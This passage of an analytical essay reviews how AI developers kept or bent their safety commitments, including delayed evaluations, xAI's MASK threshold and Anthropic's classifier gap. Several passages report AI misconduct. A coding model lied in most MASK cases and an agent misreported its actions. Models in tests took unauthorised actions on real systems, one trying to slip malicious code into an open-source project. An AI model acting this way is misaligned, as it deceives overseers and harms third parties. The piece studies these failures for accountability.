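The comparison with 31.1% exaggerates the jump, because Gemini 3 Pro answers without the extra reasoning time. Google reported 45.1% for the previous version of Deep Think in November 2025. Most people would still consider the rise to 84.6% material, and Google's rule depends on performance, regardless of the underlying model. If the additional evaluations covered dangerous capabilities and Google finished them before 12 February, it kept its promise to test and was only slow to publish. Google could settle this by disclosing when it ran the evaluations and what they covered.

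xAI's August 2025 framework allowed a model to be deployed only if it lied in fewer than half of cases on the MASK benchmark. About a week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied in 71.9% of cases. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

MASK does test what a model says in conversation, and programmers mostly use a coding model for other things. The Midas Project objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a coding model, because it acts on a computer rather than only talking. OpenAI also later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because, as an agent, it misreported what it had done. xAI's defence is the weakest of the three, since the company had set the limit itself only days before and could have included an exception for coding models. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit.

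### Running with gaps

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to these platforms. Many of the vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for.

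The August 2026 risk report, as The Next Web describes it, puts this down to a setting meant for internal use only. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, which helps to explain how the mistake lasted for eleven months. To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the stored conversations:

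| Group of transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| All those flagged as high risk | 1,197 | |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | |
| From contractors' red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random |
| Other contractors' conversations | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were about biology that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Serious help with a weapon would probably take repeated exchanges over weeks.

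That conclusion is reasonable, but the review is weakest on vendor red-teaming, where the risk was greatest. Anthropic writes that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's questions would have looked like all the other red-teaming. If the 30 transcripts were a random sample of the 378, and 35 of the 378 were real attempts, there is about a 5% chance that the sample would have missed all 35. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous material in about 133 million exchanges, and any it overlooked would not be in the table.

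A separate leak on the same platforms shows that the worry about contractors was reasonable. A few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was exposed without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the leak from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

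After discovering the classifier gap, Anthropic retroactively raised the rating in its February report from "very low" to "low", because the report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It also wrote that the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about, because such mistakes can last a long time and affect huge numbers of conversations. Anthropic says it published the details partly so that other developers would check for the same gap.

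OpenAI also ran with a gap, since its monitoring of its own training runs was incomplete until autumn 2026.

### Documented harm, lost information and added risk

The clearest documented harm came from safety tests rather than from a rushed release. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests, and an outside company's test environment had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Days later the UK institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which it had deliberately been given internet access. The institute had run the same challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, models acted against real targets, according to ai.rud.is, and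 one tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. There is no sign that a launch deadline caused them. But the incidents show that safety capacity includes secure places to run tests, and that a company that starts testing before it has them can cause the kind of damage the tests are meant to prevent.

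Grok 4 is the best example of problems after a release. xAI found that when users asked the model for its surname, it searched the web and answered "MechaHitler", a name that an earlier version had given itself while praising Hitler. When asked for opinions on political subjects, it looked up what Elon Musk thought. xAI fixed both problems by changing the model's instructions. A few days of ordinary testing might have caught them, but publishing a safety report alone would not have. No harm appears to have been traced to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think, GPT-5.3-Codex or the classifier gap.

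It is easier to show that information was lost. For 22 days, people used what was arguably the most capable model in the world without any published account of its dangers. Google eventually published a model card, so some of the loss was temporary. For Grok 4, outsiders still had no results they could use to judge the quality of the tests. Anthropic's setting had also switched off the record of flags, so the company had to reconstruct eleven months of possible warnings from raw transcripts.

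Added risk is the hardest of the three to assess because it concerns harm that might have happened. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* gives a rough idea of how often such attempts may occur. Over 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 separate, potentially concerning research efforts, some by users who had got around its regional restrictions. It couldn't tell whether any of them intended harm, and the people in its published case studies were working scientists. Efforts that deserve a closer look are therefore uncommon, but a company can't leave a safeguard off for a year and assume nobody will notice.

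Many people in the industry would say that a short delay in paperwork matters little if the company did the testing. The forum post about the overdue Mythos discussion makes roughly the same argument about that delay. Publishing a system card doesn't immediately make a model safer. If Google had found something alarming in its tests, it could have acted on it without telling anyone, and staff who spend a week polishing a report lose a week of work on the model. A rule that punished every late document could also encourage companies to publish thin ones on time.

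This argument is right within limits, but it assumes that the tests took place, which the report is supposed to demonstrate. Before 16 April, outsiders had only Google's word for that, and the card they then received was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, told Nolan and Kahn that companies that can't keep even these basic promises are releasing models too quickly. He may be reading too much into a late document. Still, a company that finished its tests before release should be able to publish a summary within days, so each further week of delay makes it a little more likely that something was missing.

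The cases differ a good deal in seriousness. Publishing the results of thorough tests three weeks late probably adds very little risk. Cutting months of testing to days may add a lot, depending on how well automation makes up for the lost time. The classifier gap could have been the most dangerous because it removed a protection that Anthropic considered necessary, though it seems to have done no damage.

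### A compulsory wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

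The wait would come before internal use, when Anthropic had the least time for tests. Companies now use new models internally well before releasing them to the public, and may never release them. A rule about public release would not have delayed Model 2, whereas a wait before internal use would have given METR or the UK institute time to examine it while its influence on later models was still small.

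The exact length of the wait matters. Of METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and November 2026, four took at least 60 days, and all took less than 90. Those reviews examined written arguments and not new models, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that with a 60-day wait, developers would often go ahead before an outside review was finished.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase describes rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. Anthropic can afford a compliance department more easily than a small competitor can, and a law that slows everyone down protects whoever is ahead. But a wait that applies only to much stronger models would fall mainly on the few companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, and rarely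 on a start-up that is catching up.

Foreign competition is a more serious objection. An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and if they are only months behind, a few waits of 90 days could use up most of the American lead. Supporters can answer that developers would lose less than the full 90 days, because they could keep working with their older models. But the more useful a new model is for research, the more time developers would lose by waiting for it, and the models most useful for research are also the ones that most need checking.

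Lawmakers would also have to define "much stronger". Model 2 would probably not count by Anthropic's general index, but it might well count if judged by how well it can substitute for the company's researchers. If developers could choose the measure, they could avoid many of the waits, just as OpenAI, Google and xAI interpreted their own rules in ways that let a release go ahead.

Others will find the proposal too weak, because a fixed wait ends whether or not anyone has finished testing. A company short of testers could let 90 days go by, learn very little and carry on. A release gate doesn't have this flaw, but Anthropic gave up most of its own partly because the wait might have lasted for years. Lawmakers could combine the two by setting a minimum of 60 days and requiring an outside evaluator to confirm the main tests are complete before the developer goes ahead. The government would then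 need many more qualified evaluators to avoid holding up every model.
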